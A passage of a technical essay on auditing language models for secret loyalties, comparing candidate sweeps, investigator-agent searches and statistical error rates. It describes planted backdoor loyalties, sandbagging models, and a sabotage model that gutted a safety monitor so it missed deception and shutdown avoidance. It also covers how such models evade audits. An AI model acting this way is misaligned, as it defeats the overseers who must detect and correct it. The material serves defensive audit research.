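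The descriptions could also mislead the predicting agent. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the agent concluded that the default setting didn't matter. Without the descriptions, the agent noticed where else the name appeared and answered correctly.

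These results seem to contradict the auditing games, where internal tools sometimes helped. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the behavior got into the model. Brief, narrow training often leaves a concept active where the prompt gives no reason for it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. The regulation features in AuditBench fit this description, as does 2vane's probe, which detected planted loyalties on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't look out of place.

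A real loyalty could resemble either kind. If an insider added a loyalty to Brennick in the last week of training, the Brennick feature might be active in unexpected contexts. If the loyalty came from favorable articles scattered through years of training text, or from an accident like the one that may explain Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, the feature might be active only in conversations about freight. In that second case, tests on planted behaviors would make the internal tools look more useful than they are.

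The agents in this experiment could read activations but not steer or ablate, because an intervention would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The experiment covers only behaviors that occur in at least 30% of replies to a given prompt. The researchers acknowledge that nobody needs a tool to answer these questions, since anyone who can query the model can make the edit and see what happens. The same is true of a candidate-driven test, where the edit is replacing Brennick's name with a rival's. The tools would matter most in an open-ended search, which this experiment doesn't cover.

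### Whether coming up with the hypothesis is the hard part

Karvonen and colleagues partly disagree that the main difficulty is thinking of the right explanation. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had revealed why a model behaved oddly. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described each behavior without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 for five explanations. In every case, the cause was among the first three explanations in at least 60% of attempts. They expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to roughly explain a behavior, which makes choosing between the guesses an important skill.

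The descriptions came from people who knew the answers, and their wording may have contained hints. The larger difference from AuditBench is that these models were given a clear description of something strange and had to explain it, while AuditBench's agents had to find the strange behavior first. Karvonen and colleagues treat guessing the hidden behavior of a specially trained model as a separate task. The hard part is noticing that an assistant recommends Brennick over equally good carriers on large contracts, since a leading model told about this pattern would probably suggest a hidden loyalty within a few guesses.

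Their pipeline could be adapted to look for such recommendations, because an auditor can tell the screening agent to flag any kind of behavior. One run over 4,714 prompts cost about $3,300 in fees for the investigating model, or $1.90 per investigation. If one prompt in 1,000 involved a large undecided freight contract, only about five would activate the loyalty, and the screening agent would have little reason to flag replies that looked like sensible advice. The agent would have a better chance if the auditor also asked it to count how often replies name each company without the user mentioning it first.

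## Dividing the budget between the two searches

An auditor usually doesn't have the budget to run both searches in full. Three simple plans are to sweep the whole list of candidates, to spend everything on separate open-ended investigations, or to use those investigations to pick about ten names and then test the ten on fresh data. Nobody seems to have compared these plans on a model with a secret loyalty, so every input below is an assumption.

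### Three plans for 80,000 conversations

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Budget | 80,000 conversations, about $6,000 at the prices assumed earlier |
| List | 200 names, with a 65% chance (c) of including the principal |
| Loyal-looking replies when the situation activates the loyalty | 18% for the principal, 6% for anyone else |
| Chance that the sweep's situations activate the loyalty | 40% |
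| Cost of one open-ended investigation | As much as 4,000 conversations, including a person's time to read the report |
| Chance that one investigation names the principal (h) | 2% |
| Chance of picking the right name from the reports without testing it (r) | 40% |
| Chance that a correctly reported name reaches the shortlist of ten (s) | 80% |
| Chance that the confirmation situations activate the loyalty | 80% |

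The 40% is lower than the 60% used earlier because each name is now tested in one kind of situation instead of ten. The confirmation figure is higher because the investigation that turned up a name also recorded what the model was doing at the time.

The sweep's chance of success is again coverage times power, c × w. Each name gets 200 conversations, and its controls get another 200. If the situations activate the loyalty, the true principal reaches the Bonferroni threshold for 200 tests (0.00025) about 61% of the time. The situations activate the loyalty with probability 0.40, so the power is 0.40 × 0.61, or about 24%. With coverage of 0.65, the sweep succeeds with probability 0.65 × 0.24, or about 16%.

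Using the whole budget for open-ended search allows k = 20 investigations. If they are independent, the chance that at least one names the principal is 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ = 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The auditor then has up to 20 different names and no test to choose between them, so the chance of reporting the right one is 0.33 × r = 13%.

**Nominate and confirm.** Ten confirmatory tests of 400 conversations each use up the price of one investigation and leave 19. The threshold is now 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005, which the true principal reaches about 88% of the time. The chance of success is:

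[1 − (1 − h)ᵏ] × s × w′ = 0.32 × 0.80 × (0.80 × 0.88) ≈ 18%

The gap between 16% and 18% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, and the sweep's power is probably the least certain input. Lamerton and Roger also trained three models on data in which only 3% to 12.5% of the conversations taught the loyalty. These models acted on the loyalty in 56% to 65% of conversations that met the activation condition, but auditors who knew the principal and not the condition elicited it in only 2 of 450 replies. Against such models, a sweep of any size would find almost nothing unless the auditor guessed the condition.

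### The coverage at which the plans break even

The sweep matches another plan when its coverage equals that plan's chance of success divided by w. Here the break-even coverage is 0.18 ÷ 0.24, or 74%, against nominate and confirm, and 55% against open-ended only. It depends heavily on h:

| Chance that one investigation names the principal | Nominate and confirm succeeds | List coverage the sweep needs to match it |
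|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 2% | 18% | 74% |
| 13% | 52% | More than 100% |

The last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's investigator agent solved its auditing game. If an agent found secret loyalties that often, open-ended search would beat even a perfect list, because a sweep finds a listed principal only 24% of the time. If the rate were 0.5%, a short list of obvious suspects would be enough to beat open-ended search. An auditor can estimate h by running the same agent on models with planted loyalties, which would do more to settle the choice of plan than refining any other input.

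### Whether the runs are independent

The formula 1 − (1 − h)ᵏ assumes that a failed run doesn't make the next one less likely to succeed. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, many pooled agents did no better than about four independent runs at h = 13% would, so the assumption may not have held there.

Even runs that share nothing can fall short of the formula, because some behaviors are much harder to find than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated attempts at math problems and at getting models to answer harmful prompts. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average across problems improved much more slowly because a few problems had tiny success rates and stayed unsolved. An auditor doesn't know how hard the loyalty in front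 of them is, so the right calculation averages over the possibilities:

chance of success = 1 − average of (1 − h)ᵏ

Using only chat, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found the animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs and one version of the bias against regulation in 1 of 16. These rates average 50%. From that average, the simple formula predicts a 94% chance that at least one of four runs would succeed. Applying the formula to each behavior separately and then averaging the results gives 61%, since the extra runs mostly find animal welfare again.

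The same correction changes the comparison of plans. Suppose one loyalty in five is fairly easy to find (h = 10%) and this agent can never find the other four (h = 0). The average h is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 19 runs succeeds drops from 32% to 17%. The chance of success for nominate and confirm falls from 18% to 10%, and the break-even coverage falls from 74% to 40%. The sweep, at 16%, is now the better plan. An auditor can check whether loyalties differ this way by running the agent ten times on each of several planted models and seeing whether the successes cluster on a few of them.

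Different agents can also make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The vote did worse because models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Likewise, twenty investigations of a model loyal to Brennick could produce one report naming Brennick and eight naming a famous carrier that all the agents find suspicious.

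### Making the runs differ

Asking an agent to be original doesn't seem to work well. *TIDE* (2026) reports that parallel agents searching for several problems at once converged on only a couple of distinct ones. Telling the later agents to look for less obvious problems raised coverage in one setting, though not to the level of a single agent, and made results worse in another. *TIDE* concludes that such instructions are no substitute for telling an agent what has already been found. An auditor could run one batch of investigations in parallel, then give the next batch a list of the names and topics already covered. The second batch would no longer be independent of the first, but it would cover more new ground than an independent batch.

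Running everything in one long sequence can narrow the range of candidates. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), sequential searches generally scored higher than parallel ones, but their candidates were less varied and grew more alike as the searches went on. Variety matters more when the aim is a shortlist, since the confirmation stage will filter out the bad names.

Changing the method can help more than changing the model. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measured which of 365 software bugs each combination of model and method found in at least two of three runs. The best combination found 86.8%. Adding the same model with a different method helped most, raising the total to 95.1%, and all 16 combinations together found 99.5%. Those bugs were much easier to find than a secret loyalty, but AuditBench shows a similar pattern. Activation oracles exposed the bias against regulation.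 They missed the special praise for Anthropic researchers, but simulated user messages exposed it. Two runs with the oracle would probably find only one of these behaviors, while one run with each tool would have a good chance of finding both.

A different model is still worth including, but one from another company may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public source links the two. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors.

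Starting prompts are the third thing to vary, and they may be the most important when searching for a hidden loyalty. Five runs that begin with procurement, elections, software security, investment advice and military planning can each meet activation conditions that the others never would, while five that begin by asking the model about its goals will probably cover the same ground.

### What nomination gains and what it loses

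Part of the gain comes from the looser threshold. For an 80% chance of detecting a principal whose loyalty the situations activate, ten tests need about 165 conversations per name and the same number for its controls, while 200 tests need about 265 of each. More of the gain comes from having fewer names: at those sizes, the ten tests use 3,300 conversations in total and the 200 use 106,000. In this example, confirmation uses so little of the budget that the auditor gives up only one investigation to run it.

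The auditor could choose the ten names by how often the open-ended search produces them. *PROBE* (2026), on agents that search for software bugs, partly supports this. Only about 60% of one run's findings turned up in another run, and the findings that recurred were more likely to match bugs that people had found. Keeping only repeated findings made the results more precise but missed more bugs. Since testing a false nomination uses only 400 conversations here, the auditor can give perhaps six places to the most frequent names and four to names that appeared once with specific evidence. Rarely produced names can then still reach the fresh test, and its results replace the frequency count.

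The main risk is that the second stage can't recover a principal the first stage missed. In the original example, no investigation names the principal 68% of the time. Another 6% of the time the right name doesn't make the shortlist, and about 8% of the time it fails confirmation. Unlimited conversations in the second stage would raise the overall chance of success from 18% to only about 20%. If none of the 19 investigations covers large freight contracts, Brennick never reaches the shortlist, even if it was number 12 on the auditor's own list. The auditor can reduce this risk by reserving a few confirmatory tests for the most suspicious listed names, whether or not they come up in an investigation.

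### Dropping candidates in rounds

A flat sweep spends as much on the least promising name as on the most promising one. Successive halving moves the effort toward names that are doing well. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes it as follows, for any set of options whose scores are noisy:

1. Divide the budget equally among the rounds. The number of rounds is log₂ of the number of options, rounded up.
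2. In each round, give every remaining option the same number of trials.
3. Drop the worst half and repeat until one option is left.

With 200 names, 80,000 conversations allow eight rounds of 10,000. Each name gets 50 conversations in the first round, and the surviving names get 100 each in the second and 200 each in the third. If the situations activate the loyalty, the principal's conversations should produce about nine loyal-looking replies in the first round, compared with three for a typical innocent name. The principal would then land in the bottom half of the names about 1% of the time.

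An auditor should stop halving well before one name is left, because the method always returns a winner, even when the model is loyal to nobody. Stopping after three rounds leaves 25 names and 50,000 conversations, enough for 1,000 fresh conversations on each name and another 1,000 on its controls. A principal whose loyalty the situations activate would almost certainly pass at a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 25 = 0.002. The sweep's chance of success rises from 16% to about 26% (0.65 × 0.40) on the same budget. The sweep would still fail if the principal's name is missing from the list or the situations don't activate the loyalty, and more conversations of the same kind won't fix either problem.

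Two features of a loyalty search make halving less safe than this suggests. If the early situations don't activate the loyalty, the principal scores like any other name and survives three rounds only one time in eight. The first round should therefore mix several kinds of situation, although this weakens the signal from each. The method also ranks names by raw score, so popular companies may push out an obscure principal that the model favors only relative to its peers. Ranking each name by its gap from a few controls fixes this but requires more conversations in the early rounds. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends halving to options whose scores differ in noise, which would also help when the list mixes companies with politicians.

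### Testing categories before members

The auditor could instead sort the 200 names into 20 groups of ten, such as politicians of one leaning, carriers of one region or the institutions of one state. Each conversation about a group names a random member. If the model favors the whole group, an 80% chance of detecting this takes about 190 conversations per group and another 190 for its controls. Testing 20 groups and then the ten members of the group that stands out takes about 11,000 conversations, roughly a tenth of the number needed to test 200 names one at a time. Two stages with 80% power each find the principal 64% of the time, so the auditor has to use some of the saved conversations to make the tests larger.

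Grouping fails if the model is loyal to only one member of the group. Only one conversation in ten then names the principal, so the group's rate of loyal-looking replies is 0.1 × 18% + 0.9 × 6% = 7.2%, barely above the usual 6%. Detecting that difference takes about 11,400 conversations per group, 60 times as many as before. All 20 groups and their controls would need more than 450,000 conversations, several times the whole budget.

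An attacker who expects group tests can weaken them by training the model to refuse to help politicians similar to its principal. Lamerton and Roger's main models hardly ever acted for similar politicians because their training included such refusals. A group that stands out is a good lead, but an ordinary score doesn't rule out a group's members. The less selective variant, trained without the refusals, mostly confused its principal with political allies, so it makes sense to group politicians by their views instead of by country.

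### When to stop

*Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) distinguishes between searching for the best option with a fixed budget, where the problem is how to allocate it, and searching to a fixed level of confidence, where the problem is when to stop. An auditor with a week before a model's release has a fixed budget and should plan the rounds in advance. A regulator who can delay a deployment has the fixed-confidence problem, and can use e-values to keep testing a candidate until the evidence is strong enough.

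Either way, the auditor should write the rules down before seeing any results:

- Fix the number of confirmatory tests and the threshold at the start. If an eleventh name turns up after ten tests at 0.005, the auditor has already used up the whole 5% allowance for false alarms. Reserving a fifth of the allowance for late arrivals avoids the problem.
- Change the set-up when new investigations mostly repeat old names. In *PatchIsland* (2026), a study of agents that repair security flaws, most agents had stopped gaining after five runs, and a mixture of different agents did better than repeating one.
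- Don't wait for the new names to run out. *PROBE* describes a stable core of common findings and an endless supply of rare ones, so a patient auditor will always find another suspect.
- Stop the open-ended stage when another run adds less than the same money would add elsewhere. In the blind-spot example, the first run adds two percentage points to the chance of naming the principal, the tenth adds 0.8 and the twentieth 0.3.

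If nobody knows what budget the search needs, the auditor can start with a small one and double it after each search that finds nothing. The total budget used is then at most a small multiple of what was needed. Each search could raise a false alarm, so the 5% false-alarm limit has to be divided among them, for instance 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on.

### Which plan to start with

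| What the auditor has | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Intelligence pointing to a few suspects | Test those names fully, with several kinds of situation for each |
| A good list, no access to the internals, a few days | Halve the list in rounds, then confirm the survivors |
| The training data, or a trusted earlier version of the model | Search the data, or compare the versions, to nominate names |
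| The weights and several weeks, but no suspects | Split the budget between halving and nomination |

Good intelligence about who the principal might be favors testing named candidates because it raises the list's coverage and often suggests the activation condition. Access to the training data favors open-ended search because it raises h. The training data and the internals were both key for Anthropic's agent, so an auditor without them should assume a rate much lower than 13%.

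The split in the last row is a reasonable default for an auditor who is unsure of the inputs. Halving the list to 25 names takes 30,000 conversations, nine investigations take 36,000, and confirming the 25 names plus ten nominees takes 14,000. Under the original assumptions, the split succeeds about 27% of the time, practically the same as the 26% from using the whole budget for halving. If the list has only a 40% chance of including the principal, the split succeeds more often than halving alone, about 20% of the time compared with 16%, because the investigations can find a principal who isn't on the list.

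## What a finding or a clean result allows the auditor to say

Whichever plan the auditor follows, the value of a finding or a clean result depends on how often the whole procedure detects a real loyalty and how often it reports one that isn't there. The significance thresholds set out earlier guard only against chance, not against errors caused by a judge model that misreads replies, badly matched controls or an agent that fixates on an early guess.

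### Measuring the audit's own error rates

The auditor can measure both rates by running the complete audit on models prepared by a separate team. That team plants a loyalty in some models, leaves others without one, and hands them all over under neutral names. The auditor doesn't know how many are loyal, uses the same lists, tools, budget and thresholds as on the real model, and gives one verdict per model. Power is the share of loyal models for which the auditor names the right principal. The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary models for which the auditor names any principal. One verdict per model is stricter than AuditBench's rule, which accepts any correct guess out of ten.

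In its 2025 auditing game, Anthropic kept the team that trained the model behind a strict information barrier. Anthropic also trained the model to conceal its objective, because at first the model readily disclosed it.

The preparing team should also check that each planted loyalty works, because failing to find one that never affects the model's behavior isn't an error. Taylor and colleagues accepted a model as a sandbagger only if its password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant over 100 samples.

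The ordinary models need as much care. A model straight from its developer is a useful test, since Lamerton and Roger had one that looked loyal in most audits. But if every loyal model has had extra training and no ordinary model has, the auditors may only be detecting the extra training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* pairs each of five models with a planted behavior, such as laziness or avoiding shutdown, with a matched control. The researchers trained both on 450 blatant examples of the behavior while letting only 5% of the weights change. In all five pairs, the model with the planted behavior showed it more strongly than its control. If either model in a pair were equally likely to show the behavior more strongly, the planted model would do so in all five pairs one time in 32.

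Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many ordinary models. If the auditors flag none of 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, they need to test 59 ordinary models with no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models and one blue team were too few to estimate detection rates.

### Anthropic's test on three saboteurs

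In January 2026, Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a small test of this kind on its own pre-release audit. The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal code and tools, and trained three copies to sabotage Anthropic's work. To make the training examples, they instructed the model to sabotage, let it plan in a private scratchpad, then deleted the instruction and the plan and kept the rest. For two of the saboteurs, the instructions were to be subtle, and for the third, to do as much damage as possible. The two benign models in the test were the starting version and a copy trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

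Like a secret loyalty, this hidden disloyalty to one company makes the model's behavior depend on whose interests are at stake.

An investigator agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs, so the monitor could no longer detect deception or attempts to avoid shutdown.

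The agent alone exposed only the most destructive saboteur. It had correctly flagged individual transcripts from the other two but left them out of its overall summary, and the two models' average scores looked like those of the benign models. All five models misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released models, and this hid the difference between these two and the benign models. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had rated as bizarre. An auditor who calibrates only the agent or only the person would therefore measure a different procedure from the one used here.

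The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and they list this as the main limitation. A model that recognizes an audit could behave well until it ends. Some saboteurs stated their goal in their scratchpads or when the agent wrote the start of their replies, which might not happen in a model that acquired its goal another way. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

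An auditor can prove sabotage from a single transcript, but not favoritism, and this is the larger gap for a loyalty search. Treutlein and colleagues expect that catching subtler sabotage would require comparing average performance across many tasks, and they have not seen their agents do this effectively.

With only five models, the error rates are also almost unknown. Detecting all three saboteurs is compatible with a true power as low as 37%, and raising no false alarms on the other two models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 78%. Someone guessing at random would classify all five correctly one time in 32, or one time in ten if told that three were saboteurs.

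### What a result does to the probability of a loyalty

Even known error rates don't give the probability that a flagged model is loyal. That also depends on the prior, the probability of a loyalty before the audit. Bayes' rule combines the three:

probability after a positive result = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

If the prior probability that a model is loyal to a hidden principal is 1%, then 10,000 audited models would include 100 loyal ones. An audit with 40% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 40 of those and 495 of the 9,900 others, so a flagged model would be loyal with probability 40 ÷ 535, or about 7.5%. The audit would clear the remaining 9,465 models, of which 60 are loyal, so a clean result lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.6%.

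| Change to one input | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 0.63% |
| Power rises from 40% to 80% | 13.9% | 0.21% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 28.8% | 0.61% |
| Prior rises from 1% to 5% | 29.6% | 3.2% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate does the most to strengthen a positive result. Even perfect power would raise the 7.5% only to 17%, while further reductions in the false-alarm rate can raise it higher. For a negative result, power matters far more than the false-alarm rate. The prior strongly affects both results, but nobody can measure it because nobody knows how many models have hidden loyalties. An auditor can avoid choosing a prior by reporting power divided by the false-alarm rate, here 40 ÷ 5 = 8. A positive result multiplies the odds of a loyalty by 8, whatever odds the reader starts with.

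Bowman's 97% also depends on his prior. Three of the five models were saboteurs, so if he began with a 60% chance for each, reaching 97% meant multiplying the odds by about 22. Evidence of the same strength would raise a 1% prior to only about 18%. He wrote "more than 97%," though, so the factor could be larger, and the gutted safety monitor would worry most people whatever their prior.

The strength of the conclusion also depends on which name is flagged. If the 1% prior is spread evenly over 200 candidates and each has a 0.025% chance of a false alarm, a flagged candidate has about a 7% chance of being the principal. If one leading suspect holds a tenth of the prior, that suspect's chance after being flagged is about 62%. The same statistical result therefore supports a much weaker conclusion about a name the auditor included only for completeness.

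A positive result from a confirmatory test on fresh requests, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, raises the original 7.5% to about 56%. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which they won't if both use the same badly matched controls.

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate makes the final probability uncertain too. If the auditors flag two of 40 ordinary models, the estimated rate is 5%, but the plausible range is about 1.4% to 16.5%. With the same prior and power, the probability after a positive result could be anywhere from about 2% to 22%.

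### What zero hits prove

If a behavior occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that zero hits leave plausible:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If none of 30 replies is a hit, the true rate could still be about 10%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 replies without a hit, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

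Repeated prompts weaken the bound. Lamerton and Roger got their 30 replies by running ten prompts three times each. If the three replies to each prompt were nearly identical, the effective sample size would be closer to ten, and zero hits would be consistent with a rate as high as 26%. The correct upper bound is probably between 10% and 26%.

The bound also covers only prompts like the ones tested. In Lamerton and Roger's audits, three sets of 600 replies had no hits. Each suggests a rate below about 0.5% on the prompts used, but the loyalty could still be strong on other prompts. Ruling out the loyalty in the earlier freight example, which shows in 0.07% of conversations, takes about 4,280 conversations without a hit.

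Auditors can count hits when a reader can recognize the behavior in a single reply. For favoritism, they can instead report the largest gap consistent with the data. If Brennick's score is 0.04 above its controls' average with a standard error of 0.05, the upper limit is about 0.12, which would mean the model chooses Brennick 53% of the time instead of 50%. An auditor who reported only "no significant difference" would leave out whether that limit was 0.12 or 1.2.

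### Whether planted loyalties stand in for real ones

Measuring a search's power on planted loyalties assumes that real ones are about as hard to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think planted ones may be easier. They ran random web text through 33 models before and after brief extra training on one subject. They averaged the change in activations at each of the first five tokens, converted it into words and used it to steer the model. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary," even though the web text was unrelated.

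An agent with these results identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat. The researchers suspect that the models overfit, learning to represent the subject all the time because every training example shared it. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. In *narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) add that narrow training doesn't constrain most of what a model does, so odd behavior can appear elsewhere. Calibrating on such models could therefore overstate what internal tools can do, as the tools' failure on behaviors nobody planted also suggests.

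Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. When half the data was unrelated text, their agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behavior.

Later work complicates that advice. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the earlier and later models gave to every possible next token, and counted which tokens the training had boosted most often. This revealed more of the planted subject than the activation method did at every mixture tested, including one with twice as much unrelated text as planted text. An auditor may therefore still be able to read a diluted trace with a better tool, at least if they have the earlier model.

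In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used, but how easily internal tools found a quirk still varied widely with the method. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and barely changed it in four.

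In the same experiments, quirks were usually among the hardest to find when they were added during the model's original preference training. They were also harder to find in a second model trained on the replies of a model with a planted quirk, where oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for models trained directly. The models had only about a billion weights, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for large models or for loyalties.

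Planted models can also be unrealistically hard to read. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that narrow training sometimes damages a model's general abilities. Across 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). If an auditor misses a loyalty in a damaged model, the damage may be the reason. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the planted model's weights with the original's, which restores some ability but can weaken the planted behavior.

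Another option is to test on behavior that developers trained into real products. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly. Simple probes trained on unrelated true and false statements detected the false answers well and used less compute than asking the model to check itself. This behavior is closer to serving a government's interests than cake baking is. But the researchers already knew which subjects to ask about, so the study provides little evidence about finding an unknown principal.

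An auditor should therefore plant loyalties in several ways, including the two harder ones, check that the models still work normally, and report power separately for each. The lowest figure is the safest one to use when interpreting a clean result. A high figure from narrow training alone shows that the tools work on easy cases.

### What the report should contain

Somebody who distrusts the auditor should be able to repeat the work.

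| Item | Search through named candidates | Open-ended search |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every name, alias and control, and why the auditor chose it | The texts and tasks, and what counted as ordinary |
| Number of tests | Candidates, situations, features and replies per name | Investigations, tools, and every test the agents ran |
| Thresholds | The significance threshold, the correction and the smallest gap that mattered | The rule for turning an oddity into a lead, and the threshold for confirming it |
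| Prompts | Full wording, with the activation conditions covered | Starting prompts and the ones the agents wrote |
| Failed leads | Names that stood out at first but failed on fresh requests | Explanations the auditor dropped, and why |
| Results on known models | Power with the principal on the list, and false alarms | How often a run named the principal, and how many wrong names it produced |

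Both reports should also state the model version, the dates and the auditor's access to weights, training data and earlier versions. The prompts and the list of failed leads should go in a confidential annex, because publishing the prompts would help an attacker train a model to evade the audit, and publishing the list would cast suspicion on innocent people and companies.

A clean result could read as follows, with invented figures:

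> The auditors found no evidence that this version of the model favors any of the 200 parties in Annex A over comparable parties. The data rule out average gaps larger than 0.12 in the situations tested. In blind trials, the same procedure identified the principal in 16 of 40 models with planted loyalties, so it could easily miss a real one. It also raised a false alarm on 2 of 40 models without a planted loyalty. The auditors did not test parties outside the list or loyalties that appear only when a password is given.

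"The model has no secret loyalties" would claim much more than this audit could support.

A positive result for Brennick could read:

> The auditors found evidence of favoritism toward Brennick Freight. When offers were equal on fresh requests, the model assigned Brennick a probability of about 70%, compared with about 52% for 19 similar carriers. Removing one internal direction associated with Brennick closed about five-sixths of the gap. Another developer's model showed a gap about a quarter as large, which Brennick's reputation may explain. The auditors do not know what caused the rest, whether anyone intended it, or whether Brennick knew about it.

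The wording is "favoritism" because Forethought's definition of a secret loyalty requires that somebody caused it intentionally. A careless choice of training data could produce the same measurements, as could an employee who admires Brennick or a competitor who wants Brennick to take the blame.

Testing earlier versions of the model can help narrow down the cause. If Brennick's gap is 0.10 before the last two weeks of training and 0.76 afterward, something in those two weeks probably produced it. Retraining without a suspect batch of examples would test whether that batch was responsible. To show that someone installed the preference on purpose, investigators would still need evidence from outside the model, such as access logs, messages or testimony from whoever supplied the examples.
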